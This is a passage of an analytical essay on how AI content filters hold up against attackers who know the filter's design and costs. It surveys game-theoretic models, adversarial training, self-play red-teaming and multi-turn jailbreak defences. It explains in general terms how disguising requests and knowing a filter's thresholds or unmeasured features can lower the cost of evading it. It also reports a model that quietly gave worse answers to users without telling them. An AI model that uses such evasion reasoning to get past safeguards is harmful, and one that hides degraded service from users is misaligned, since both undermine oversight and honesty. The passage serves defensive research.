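# Robustness of AI content filters against attackers who know the filter and its costs

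## The game between a content filter and an informed attacker

A content filter is a classifier that decides whether an AI system may answer a request, or whether the user may see the answer. It works alongside the refusals that a developer trains into the AI model, and it can be a separate model or a small component attached to the main one. The best-documented filters guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers use filters because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in tests that its first generation of filters cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

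A figure like that holds for one set of attacks. Attackers see what fails and send something else, and the developer then changes the filter. Email providers and spammers had already been through several rounds of this when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described it as a game in which both sides' moves have costs. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, traces the start of the field to that paper. The 2004 model fits AI filters surprisingly well in some respects and badly in others.

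### Where the filter sits

A request filter checks the prompt before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer, usually while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first-generation system, which used both. Its request filter was also meant to catch attempts to get around the output filter.

Neither filter in that pair received the whole conversation, and an answer can look harmless by itself but be harmful in light of the request that produced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a single filter that evaluates an output together with the request that led to it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about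 half the rate per query, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the designs guarded different Claude models. The exchange classifier also needed about 50% more computation.

To reduce the compute needed, the same team built a cascade, a filter whose first stage uses little compute to check every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes while producing an answer. In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

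Some classifiers flag content without filtering it. Since June 2026 Anthropic has had Claude assess many conversations for signs of harm just after replying, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. On one model, Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It doesn't block anything, and its flags can lead to an investigation only after the user has received the answer.

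### What the attacker knows

Evasion means changing harmful content so that it passes the filter but is still useful to the attacker. How hard this is depends on what the attacker knows about the filter.

An attacker who knows the decision rule knows which features the filter measures, how much each one counts and at what score blocking starts, and can therefore calculate which change will get a text through without testing it on the filter. An attacker who knows only the features knows what kind of change might matter, but not how much of it is enough. An attacker who sees only verdicts learns from each attempt only whether that text passed.

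NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system, in a black-box attack the attacker has little more than the ability to send queries and see results, and gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST classes adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence in place, as white-box. Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. They also object to the idea of an attacker with zero knowledge. Anyone who attacks a filter knows what it is for and must have some idea of which changes could affect it, because otherwise no change would alter its output.

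Commercial AI filters fall between fully public and fully secret. Cunningham and colleagues published the design of their cascade, including the formula that gives the probe 55% of the weight in the final score and the second classifier 45%, but not the trained parameters. Attackers can normally see a filter's verdict because the model refuses when a prompt is blocked. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic tried hiding the verdict in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was to give worse answers, without saying so, to prompts that seemed aimed at building rival frontier models. This hid the verdict from all users, not only attackers, and researchers protested that they could no longer trust their measurements. Within days, Anthropic switched to openly downgrading to a weaker model.

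### Best responses and two kinds of equilibrium

A best response is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other player does. Two notions of equilibrium build on this idea, and they suit different situations.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, expecting the other to observe the commitment and give a best response. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) has the defender move first by choosing a filter. For each filter it could deploy, the defender works out how an attacker who can inspect that filter would change his content. It then picks the filter with the lowest loss after the change. If several changes are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes he will make the one that is worst for the defender.

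A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) state that it is rational for an attacker to play such an equilibrium only if four conditions hold: both sides move at the same time, each knows the other's costs and options, each acts to minimise its own costs, and there is only one equilibrium. If there is more than one, and each side plays its part of a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either.

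The choice between the two models depends on what the attacker and defender know about each other. Brückner and Scheffer warn against the Nash strategy when the attacker can probe the filter before choosing his content, as he ordinarily can with a public AI system. But Brückner and colleagues call the Stackelberg model's assumption of a fully informed attacker usually pessimistic, because email providers and card companies do not publish complete accounts of their defences. The Stackelberg model also assumes that the defender has perfect information about the attacker's costs and possible moves, as the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes.

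Neither model requires one side's loss to be the other's gain. A fraudster wants profit, while an email provider wants to catch spam without losing real mail. These goals conflict, but they are not exact opposites. A defender who assumes the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible will often be too pessimistic and block content unnecessarily.

### The model of Dalvi and colleagues

In the 2004 model an item x, such as an email, is a list of feature values. Its true class y is harmful (+) or harmless (−). The defender chooses a classifier C. The attacker chooses a transformation A, which turns each harmful item x into a disguised version A(x) and leaves harmless items alone, since other people send those. Four quantities set the incentives:

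- V_i is the measurement cost of feature i, which the defender pays to observe it. The defender may leave expensive features unmeasured.
- U_C(verdict, y) is the defender's utility from a verdict on an item of class y. It is positive for right decisions and negative for the two kinds of mistake: the false positive, a harmless item that the filter blocks, and the false negative, a harmful item that it lets through.
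- W(x, x′) is the transformation cost, which the attacker pays to turn x into x′. It is the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes, and leaving a feature alone is free.
- U_A(verdict, y) is the attacker's utility, positive when a harmful item passes and negative when the filter catches it.

Each side maximises an average over all the items that turn up, weighted by their probability P(x, y):

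Defender's expected utility = Σ P(x, y) · [ U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ V_i ], where the inner sum runs over the features measured

Attacker's expected utility = Σ P(x, y) · [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

Both lines contain C(A(x)), the filter's verdict on the disguised item. This shared term makes the problem a game, because neither side can compute its best choice without a guess about the other's.

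The attacker's half of the game has a simple solution. His gain from passing is the difference in utility between getting a harmful item through and having it caught, U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +). For an item that the filter would block, he looks for the lowest-cost disguise that passes. He uses it if it costs less than the gain, but if it costs more, he leaves the item as it is and the filter catches it. Dalvi and colleagues write that a spammer will not alter his emails "to the point where they no longer help sell his product".

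For the defender, the utilities fix the threshold. Setting measurement costs aside, the best rule is to block an item when the odds that it is harmful exceed

[ U_C(−, −) − U_C(+, −) ] / [ U_C(+, +) − U_C(−, +) ]

Suppose a right decision scores 1, a false negative scores −1 and a false positive scores −10. The filter should then block only when the odds of harm exceed 11/2, or 5.5, which is a probability of about 85%. If a false positive scores −1,000, the threshold rises to 99.8%. An attacker who knows how much a developer wants to avoid blocking legitimate customers therefore has some idea of how suspicious content can look before the filter blocks it. Knowing the measurement costs also helps the attacker, who never needs to disguise a feature that the defender has found too expensive to measure.

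Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides know all of these parameters, though they admit that rough guesses are more likely in practice. They prove that a Nash equilibrium exists in one special case, where each change from one item to another either costs one unit or is impossible, and leave the general question open. They compute a single exchange of moves, in which the attacker makes his best response to a filter that does not expect him, and the filter then makes its best response to that attacker. On spam, the filter that anticipated the attacker did far better than an ordinary one. When the two sides kept taking turns, their strategies did not always stabilize.

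Some later work leaves out these costs. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models jailbreaking as a Stackelberg game over several turns of conversation. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both 0. These final payoffs include no penalty for disguising a request, so the attacker never loses by trying. They also include no penalty for refusing a harmless question, so by these payoffs alone, the defender could do no better than to refuse every request.

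### From email to AI systems

Measurement cost matters more for AI filters than it did for spam. Dalvi and colleagues had to leave that part of their framework untested because looking up the words in an email takes almost no computation, whereas running a language model over every exchange takes a lot. Anthropic's first generation of filters added 23.7% to the cost of computation, and the company puts the current design at about 1%. The saving comes from the difference in computation between a probe and a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Delay and human review are also measurement costs. The 2004 formula also allows for a cascade, since the set of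 measured features can differ from item to item.

The defender's utilities depend partly on how often the filter refuses harmless queries and how much harm each refusal does. The first-generation filter refused 0.38% of harmless queries, or about one in 260, and the newer one refused 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The harm from each refusal is harder to estimate. When Claude Fable 5 came out, a journalist at Understanding AI set off the filter by asking "What is protein?" A weaker model answered him instead, which is less harmful than a flat refusal and so justifies a somewhat more sensitive filter.

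A deeper difficulty is the model's assumption that every item has a true class y, either harmful or harmless. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes requests about viruses whose answers could help someone make a weapon, develop a vaccine or forecast how an outbreak spreads. In one case the text looked like a civilian grant application, and Anthropic became more suspicious when it learned that the work would take place at a military facility. A filter that reads only the exchange cannot measure that feature.

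In the case described in the same report, Anthropic banned the accounts and the same people repeatedly tried to get back in by other routes, so passing was clearly worth a lot to them. In the model, a ban makes being caught worse, which widens the difference between passing and failing and so raises the amount an attacker will spend on disguise. This happens because the model assumes that the attacker always sends something. Real attackers can also stay away, and the prospect of a ban may be enough to make them do so.

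The old model fits modern filters least well in its treatment of transformation cost. A spam filter of 2004 had a fixed list of features, the words in its vocabulary, and each could be assigned a removal cost. A modern classifier derives its features from the text as a whole, and the same request can be worded in countless ways. The probe comes closest to the old model, since it also adds up weighted numbers and compares the sum with a threshold. But an attacker can change activations only by changing the text, and one change of wording shifts thousands of them at once, so the total cost of evading the filter is no longer a sum of separate costs for each feature.

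The usefulness lost in rewording is also hard to estimate because nobody can directly measure how useful a harmful answer is. As a stand-in, Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. They asked the questions plainly and then under two kinds of disguise that had worked against the older filters. Accuracy was 74.2% without disguise, 49% under the first and 32.3% under the second. Guessing among the four options yields 25%, so the second disguise removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The first did less damage, and the team expects attackers to find disguises that do even less. But exam accuracy is only a rough guide to what an attacker loses, because a clumsy disguise will hurt performance on some tasks less than on exam questions.

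The 2004 model counts the attacker's effort and losses separately for each item, but much of the effort of a jailbreak goes into finding it. The one universal attack that testers found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours by their own estimate. The attacker can then reuse the same disguise until the defender notices. Each use still brings a loss of quality, but the search effort per request falls as the number of requests grows.

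### A filter with three features

A small example has none of these complications and shows how the parts work together. A filter gives every piece of content a score that starts at −1. Feature A adds 2.0, feature B adds 1.5 and feature C adds 1.0. The filter blocks anything that scores above 0. Removing the features costs the attacker 8 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. His content has all three, so it scores 3.5, and getting it through is worth 12 to him. Removing any single feature is not enough. These are his other options, with a second and stricter threshold alongside:

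| Features removed | Cost to the attacker | Score left | Threshold 0 | Threshold −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3.5 | blocked | blocked |
| B and C | 5 | 1.0 | blocked | blocked |
| A and C | 10 | 0.5 | blocked | blocked |
| A and B | 11 | 0 | passes | blocked |
| A, B and C | 13 | −1.0 | passes | passes |

At threshold 0, the attacker's lowest-cost successful disguise removes features A and B at a cost of 11. The gain is 12, so he goes ahead and nets 1. If the defender lowers the threshold to −0.5, the attacker must remove all three features at a cost of 13, which exceeds the gain, so he stops.

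The stricter threshold also blocks harmless content that has feature C and no other features, which scores exactly 0 and used to pass. With the utilities from before (1 for a right decision, −1 for a false negative, −10 for a false positive), each attack that the change stops raises the defender's utility by 2, and each new false positive lowers it by 11. The change therefore benefits the defender only if it stops more than 5.5 attacks for every innocent item it blocks. A developer who worries more about weapons than about annoying students would set the penalties very differently and reach the opposite conclusion. The change stops only attackers who gain between 11 and 13 from a successful attack. Those who gain less had already given up, and those who gain more still get through, though their net gain falls by 2.

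Saving money on measurement can lower the attacker's cost. Suppose that at threshold 0 the defender does not measure B. The attacker's content then scores 2.0, and the attacker can bring it to 0 by removing A alone, which costs 8 instead of 11. If the defender skips C instead, the attacker's cost stays at 11. Although C predicts harm, the defender could stop measuring it at this threshold without making evasion cheaper for this attacker.

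The example also shows how the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria differ. Suppose attacks are common enough to make the lower threshold, −0.5, worth its false positives. If the defender commits to −0.5 and the attacker can see it, the attacker stops disguising his content, which is the Stackelberg outcome. If both choose at once, this pair of choices is not an equilibrium. Against an attacker who doesn't disguise his content, the defender would rather return to 0, which still blocks that content and lets the innocent items pass again. But at 0 the attacker would rather disguise his content. With these two thresholds, no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, and the only equilibrium uses mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

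People have proposed five strategies for the defender in this game. The defender can design the filter against the attacker's best response, so that it still works after the attacker has studied it and adapted. It can stop trying to anticipate attacks and focus on retraining quickly after each one. It can keep the decision rule secret or vary it at random, so that the attacker is unsure what he is responding to. It can look for features so expensive to disguise that evasion costs more than it brings in. Or it can accept that filtering alone cannot stop a determined attacker, and rely on other safeguards for the cases that get through.

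## The case for designing the filter against the attacker's best response

A developer that deploys an ordinary filter and repairs it after each attack accepts that every new disguise will work for a while. With spam, this means a few more unwanted emails, but with instructions for a weapon, one success may be enough to cause the harm. The developer can instead calculate before deployment how an attacker would disguise content in response to the filter, and build the filter to catch the disguised version.

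The defender is in a good position to make this calculation. It has the filter's exact parameters, which the attacker usually has to guess, and it can attack its own filter as often as it likes. It also needs the attacker's transformation costs, which it can only estimate. But a developer who trains an ordinary filter on past content is guessing too, by assuming that attackers will keep sending the same content, which they are unlikely to do once the filter starts blocking it.

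### The attacker's cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues worked through the full calculation for naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. For each word, naive Bayes estimates the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios for all the words in a message. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds the threshold set by the defender's utilities. To get a blocked message through, the attacker has to close the gap between its total and the threshold.

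He can choose from a list of changes, each with a cost W and a reduction R in the score. Let d be 1 for a change he makes and 0 for a change he leaves out. His problem is then to

minimise Σ W · d, subject to Σ R · d ≥ gap, with at most one change per feature.

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. A small one can be solved by listing the options, as in the table for the three-feature filter, but thousands of words give far too many combinations to list. The problem is also at least as hard as the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

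Dalvi and colleagues get around this by rounding the score reductions to whole units. They then compute the lowest-cost way to lower the score by one unit, two units and so on, first with only one feature available, then with two, until all the features are included. Each answer requires only a comparison of earlier answers, and the last one is the lowest-cost way to disguise the message.

### The defender's reply

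Once the attacker follows this strategy, legitimate mail looks the same as before. What changes is how often each text turns up as spam. A text x′ may now be spam that someone wrote that way, or it may be the disguised form of some other message. The new classifier adds up all the possibilities:

P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over every spam message x that the attacker would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the attacker would leave it unchanged, because it already passes the filter or because no disguise is worthwhile. The classifier then applies the same threshold to the odds as before.

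Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and a certain text makes up one in 100,000 legitimate messages but only one in a million spam messages. The odds that it is spam are 1 to 10, so an ordinary filter lets it through. But suppose the same text is the cheapest disguise for messages that together make up one in 1,000 of all spam. The odds are then about 100 to 1, above the threshold of 5.5 from the earlier example, so a filter that accounts for the disguise blocks it.

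To apply the formula, the defender has to find every message that the attacker would turn into x′. There are too many possible messages to check them all, so Dalvi and colleagues work backwards from x′. They prove that if x′ is the minimum-cost disguise for a message that needs several changes, it is also the minimum-cost disguise for any version that needs only some of those changes. The defender can therefore start with messages that differ from x′ in a single feature. Those alone give a lower bound on the sum, and this bound was good enough in the experiments, where classification took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

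The calculation can also reduce false positives. Some legitimate messages score just above the ordinary threshold. A spammer would have disguised such a message, so one that arrives undisguised is probably legitimate, and the new classifier lets it through.

### Results on spam

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Each spam message that got through earned the attacker 20. In one test he could add words at a cost of 1 each, in another he paid by the length of the added words, and in a third he could replace words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each. With a penalty of 10 for each false positive, these were the results:

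| Attack | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Ordinary filter: false positives | Adversary-aware filter: spam missed | Adversary-aware filter: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the adversary-aware filter reversed the whole effect. Synonyms were less effective against the ordinary filter but harder to counter. The adversary-aware filter missed 34% of the spam with synonyms, compared with 20% for the ordinary filter when it wasn't under attack. The pattern held when Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for a false positive to 1,000. The adversary-aware filter then missed 164 messages with added words and 229 with synonyms, and it blocked no legitimate mail in either test.

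These are excellent results, but the conditions favoured the defender. Each side knew the other's parameters, the experiments left out measurement costs, and nobody had tampered with the training data. The defender also knew which kind of attack to expect, because Dalvi and colleagues never tested a filter prepared for added words against an attacker who substituted synonyms. The attacker was responding to the ordinary filter, unaware that the defender had replaced it.

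### Choosing a filter with the reply included

A defender who plans only for the attacker's response to the old filter remains vulnerable, because an attacker who can observe the new filter will respond to that one instead. In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction games, the defender avoids this weakness by judging every filter by its loss after the attacker responds to it.

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study a version in which the attacker's reply has an exact formula. The filter gives each feature a weight and scores an item x by the weighted sum w·x. The attacker would like the score to be z, and he changes x into the x̂ that minimises

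(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²

The first term measures how far he is from the score he wants. The second is his transformation cost, which grows with the square of the change and is steeper when γ is larger. At his best choice the score becomes

(w·x + αz) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖² / γ

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the filter's squared weights. The disguised score is a weighted average of the honest score and the score the attacker wants, and larger filter weights move it closer to the latter.

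Suppose that a harmful item scores 1, the attacker wants it to score 0, and γ is 1. If the whole score comes from one feature with a weight of 1, then α is 1 and the attacker can lower the score to 0.5. If it comes from four features with a weight of ¼ each, then α is ¼ and the attacker can lower the score only to 0.8. On undisguised data, the two filters may be equally accurate, or the single-feature filter may be slightly more accurate. A developer who looks only at past data therefore has no reason to spread the weight across several features, while one who also accounts for the attacker's response does.

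Finding the best filter is hard because each candidate requires recalculating the attacker's best response. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases efficiently. For linear filters and squared errors, earlier researchers found a change of variables that turns the game into an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere. Wei and colleagues solve this by alternating between solving a linear system with fixed coefficients and rescaling the result to the right length. On sparse artificial data with 30,000 features and 15,000 examples, their algorithm took 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the best competing algorithm and 342 seconds for an established exact method. With three times as many examples as features, the competitor was faster. On real data, their result differed from that of the exact method by less than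 0.01%.

Computing time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for this class of games. But "global optimality" in the paper's title means the best linear filter against an attacker with exactly this cost function. The real datasets covered subjects such as wine quality and insurance charges, and none came from a content filter. Wei and colleagues leave highly nonlinear predictors, which include most modern filters, to future work. Even for a probe, γ‖x̂ − x‖² poorly describes the attacker's effort, since he can change the activations only through the text.

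If neither side sees the other's choice first, the defender needs a Nash equilibrium, preferably a unique one. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer proved that their static game has exactly one under certain conditions, mainly that both sides' losses are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima) and that both sides face a steep enough penalty for extreme choices. The defender is penalised for large weights, and the attacker for moving far from his original data. The guarantee can fail when the attacker's penalty for disguising his data is small, which is when the defender needs the guarantee most. Neural-network filters also generally fail the convexity condition. Without these conditions there may be several equilibria, or only randomised ones, as in the three-feature example.

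### Strategic classification

The same order of moves occurs outside security, for instance when applicants adjust their applications to a published admission rule. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt and colleagues, examines how hard it is to learn a good rule when people will pay to change their features in response. The authors found an efficient method for what they call separable costs, where moving from x to y costs

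c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

The attacker's cost of moving from x to y is c₂(y) minus c₁(x), or zero if c₁(x) is at least as large as c₂(y).

This simplifies the problem. An attacker who gains g by getting through benefits from submitting any accepted y whose price is below c₁(x) + g. He only needs to consider the accepted item with the lowest price, which is the same for every attacker, whatever x he starts from. If that price is m, everyone whose c₁(x) exceeds m − g gets through and everyone else is stopped. However complicated the filter is, its effect on people who respond to it is determined by one threshold on c₁(x), so the defender only has to learn that threshold.

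*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) proves a bound on a complexity measure that captures how many different patterns of verdicts a family of filters can still produce after people have adapted. The lower the measure, the fewer examples a developer needs. With separable costs, the measure is at most 2 for any family of filters, as long as nobody is indifferent to the verdict.

Separable costs are unrealistic for content filters because they imply that everyone can switch to the same low-cost, acceptable item, which is also what makes learning easy. A soup recipe is easy to write and any filter will accept it, but someone who wants to make a toxin gains nothing by asking for one instead. His cost of rewording a request x as y depends on how much of x survives in y, so it can't be split into one term for x and another for y. Strategic classification also assumes that everyone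 responds to the rule, including the people it ought to accept, whereas most people with harmless requests just type them in.

Hardt and colleagues extend their result to cost functions that are the minimum of k separable functions. Any cost function on a finite set of items has this form, so in principle the method covers rewording too. But the number of examples the method needs depends on k, and for a general cost function k grows with the number of possible items, which for text is practically unlimited.

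### Training against a generator

Nobody can list the features of a text and assign a cost to changing each one, so researchers working with language models use another model to search for disguises. In this method, called adversarial training, the developer looks for altered examples that the current filter gets wrong, trains the filter on them, and repeats. This is a minimax problem, in which the defender chooses the filter that minimises the largest error an attacker can cause. It is also a zero-sum game, so the attacker is assumed to gain exactly what the defender loses. Transformation costs appear only as a limit or a penalty on how far the altered text may depart from an ordinary one.

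Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, applied this to guard models, which are content filters made from small language models. Theirs is called DuoGuard. They began with about two million labelled examples in four languages, 81% of them in English. For each example, a generator with 8 billion parameters wrote eight new versions that were supposed to keep the original label. The versions that the classifier got wrong went into its training data, and the team retrained it from scratch. They also trained the generator to prefer the versions that had fooled the classifier. In simplified form, the two models play

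min over classifiers, max over generators: E[ −log p(correct label | generated text) ] − β · D

The first term is the classifier's error. D measures how far the generator's output has drifted from that of the original generator, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is only a loose proxy for the transformation cost, because it penalizes text that the original generator would rarely have written, and that rarity has little to do with whether the text is still useful to an attacker.

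The finished DuoGuard classifier has half a billion parameters. It averaged an F1 score of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, where F1 combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, averaged 63.4, though it scored higher than DuoGuard on two of the six. DuoGuard also has a lower measurement cost, since it took 16 milliseconds per input and Llama Guard 3 took 59.

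It is less clear how much of this comes from the game. The generated examples helped most with Spanish and German, where the team had few real ones, and the benchmarks were collections of text that did not adapt to the classifier. The results show that two-player training is a good way to produce training data, but they are much weaker evidence of how DuoGuard would hold up against someone trying to evade it.

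Deng and colleagues also prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium and that, for a suitable β, the two models approach it if each keeps making its best response, with the distance shrinking by at least a fixed factor every round. The proof assumes that the number of possible texts is finite, that the classifier never gives either label less than some minimum probability, and that no text's probability is too low. It also assumes that each player can choose any probability distribution, while real training adjusts the parameters of a neural network and stops after a few rounds.

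The condition on β may be the most restrictive. In the proof, the bound on how much the generator reacts to a change in the classifier grows with the number of possible texts and falls as β rises. For realistic text, the theorem therefore seems to need a β so large that the generator would hardly depart from the original. Even at the equilibrium, the classifier is only as good as possible against this generator with this penalty. It can still make mistakes, and the theorem does not cover an attacker who writes differently from the generator.

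### Self-play

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model to play both attacker and defender. In this system, Self-RedTeam, the defender is the language model itself rather than a separate filter, but the game is similar to the one between an attacker and a filter. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious. The defender responds, a separate judge model assesses the exchange, and both roles learn from the result. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. False positives therefore count against the defender, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

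The team tested five small open models from the 2024 Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. On one set of disguised harmful requests, self-play training against an attacker that kept changing cut the largest model's rate of harmful answers from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks lowered the rate only to 50.5%. One reason for the difference was that self-play produced more varied attacks. When the team trained an attacker against a defender that stayed the same, 86% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%.

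After self-play, the largest model also refused more of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, 3.1% compared with 0.8% before. These are the hardest harmless requests to classify, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower, but an increase of that size would matter to a company with many customers.

The paper's theorem is stronger than its empirical results. By the theorem, if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every possible prompt. An unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, a refusal scores 0, and any other safe answer scores at least 0. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could then send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium.

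Liu and colleagues point out that this describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge model, which can be wrong. The proof also relies on a defender that can always fall back on refusing everything, but in the game the team trained, the defender loses if it refuses a harmless request. Liu and colleagues handle this by restricting the theorem to defenders that do not refuse harmless requests, and they maintain that the proof still applies unchanged. But that restriction rules out refusing everything, so the proof now needs a defender that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and building one would already solve the filtering problem.

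### Looking several turns ahead

In both of these training games, the attacker gets one attempt at a time. Han and Zhu's *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* models a multi-turn game, in which an answer that is safe by itself can enable a harmful follow-up. Their defence is called the Purple Agent. Whenever the model answers a prompt safely, the agent simulates prompts that an attacker might try next and records the ones that would succeed. It also records every real jailbreak. If a later prompt is very similar to a recorded one, the agent blocks it before it reaches the model.

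Han and Zhu ran an automated attacker against DeepSeek-V3 for 200 rounds. On average it found 79.0 jailbreaks without the defence and 39.4 with it. In shorter tests of 100 rounds, the number fell from 31.0 to 18.0 on Qwen-Plus but only from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama 3.1. Each test had five runs and the results varied considerably between them, so the improvement on Llama could be due to chance.

The paper explains the results by a local ε-equilibrium, in which the latest prompt has failed and similar prompts would, on average, succeed at a rate of at most ε, a small number. This condition is much weaker than the usual one, because an attacker making a best response looks for the best prompt available. If one in a hundred similar prompts works, the average success rate is only 0.01, but an attacker who can keep trying will find the one that works. He can also start again with a very different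 prompt. The 39 jailbreaks that still got through show that this can happen.

Han and Zhu also call the defence precise because it made only about 10 blocks per run in the simulations. But they report no test on harmless prompts, so the false positive rate is unknown.

### When the real attacker is different

An obvious objection to all of these methods is that they prepare the filter for an attacker the developer has imagined, and the real one may behave differently. The 2004 spam filter is an extreme example of how much a best response can depend on the behaviour it assumes. Its formula gives a text zero probability of being spam if a spammer would have disguised it before sending it. In the test with added words, the spammer could disguise all 387 messages that the ordinary filter had caught. The formula therefore implies that the new filter would have let those messages through if the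 spammer had sent them undisguised, though Dalvi and colleagues did not test this. A developer can fix the problem by keeping the ordinary filter running alongside the new one and accepting its two false positives.

Errors about costs can do similar damage. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeats a spam experiment by Hardt and colleagues in which the true transformation costs differ slightly from the linear costs their algorithm assumes. An ordinary classifier was 81% accurate on unaltered data but only about 54% accurate once people could respond to it, when guessing would have given 50%. A method that used the correct costs reached about 80% in most settings. Nearly all of the lost accuracy was therefore recoverable, but only by a defender who knew the costs. How a defender could learn them for AI filters is a separate question.

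Self-play has the same problem. During training, Liu and colleagues' defender avoided giving its opponent harmful answers almost 100% of the time. The team then tested three of the trained models against X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans over several turns of conversation. It succeeded in 62% to 80% of cases, compared with 76% to 88% before training. Training gave more protection against other attacks that, like the training game, used a single turn. One of them succeeded only about half as often as before. Training therefore helped against unfamiliar attackers, but it helped most against those whose moves resembled the ones in the game.

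This weakens the case for designing against a best response but doesn't overturn it. A filter prepared for no adaptation missed all 481 spam messages and did little better than guessing in the later experiment. Even an inaccurate model of the attacker can improve on that. Developers can also learn from the failures what to add. If an attack over several turns gets through, they can include several turns in the training game, as Han and Zhu did.

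Each additional move makes the imagined attacker stronger, and a filter that has to withstand a stronger attacker tends to block more harmless content. Liu and colleagues compared their method with latent adversarial training, in which the imagined attacker can tamper directly with the model's internal activations, something no real user of a commercial system can do. Latent adversarial training stopped nearly all harmful answers, but one Llama model went from answering 92.4% of a set of harmless questions to answering 0.4%. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and a team more familiar with latent adversarial training might have found better settings for it. Still, a developer cannot prepare for every conceivable attacker and has to decide in advance which ones to leave out.

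## The case for retraining quickly after each attack

A developer can wait to see which attacks arrive and change the filter so quickly that each one works only briefly, instead of choosing in advance which attackers to prepare for. The developer also learns something from each attack about what attackers want and what they find easy to do, which it would otherwise have to guess. Many security specialists nevertheless dismiss this approach as chasing bugs.

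### When reacting is as good as planning

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives the main theoretical argument. It models a company's computer network as a graph. Each node is a state that an attacker can bring about, such as control of a web server, and has a reward for him. Each edge is a step from one state to another. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the edges, and spending d on an edge adds d/w to the attacker's cost of using it. The attack surface w is larger for edges that are harder to defend. The attacker's profit is the sum of the rewards along his path minus the cost of its edges.

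The two sides play repeatedly. In each round the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which path he took. The defender never learns the rewards, and doesn't know that an edge exists until someone attacks through it. The learning rule gives each known edge a share of the budget in proportion to

(1/β)^(n/w)

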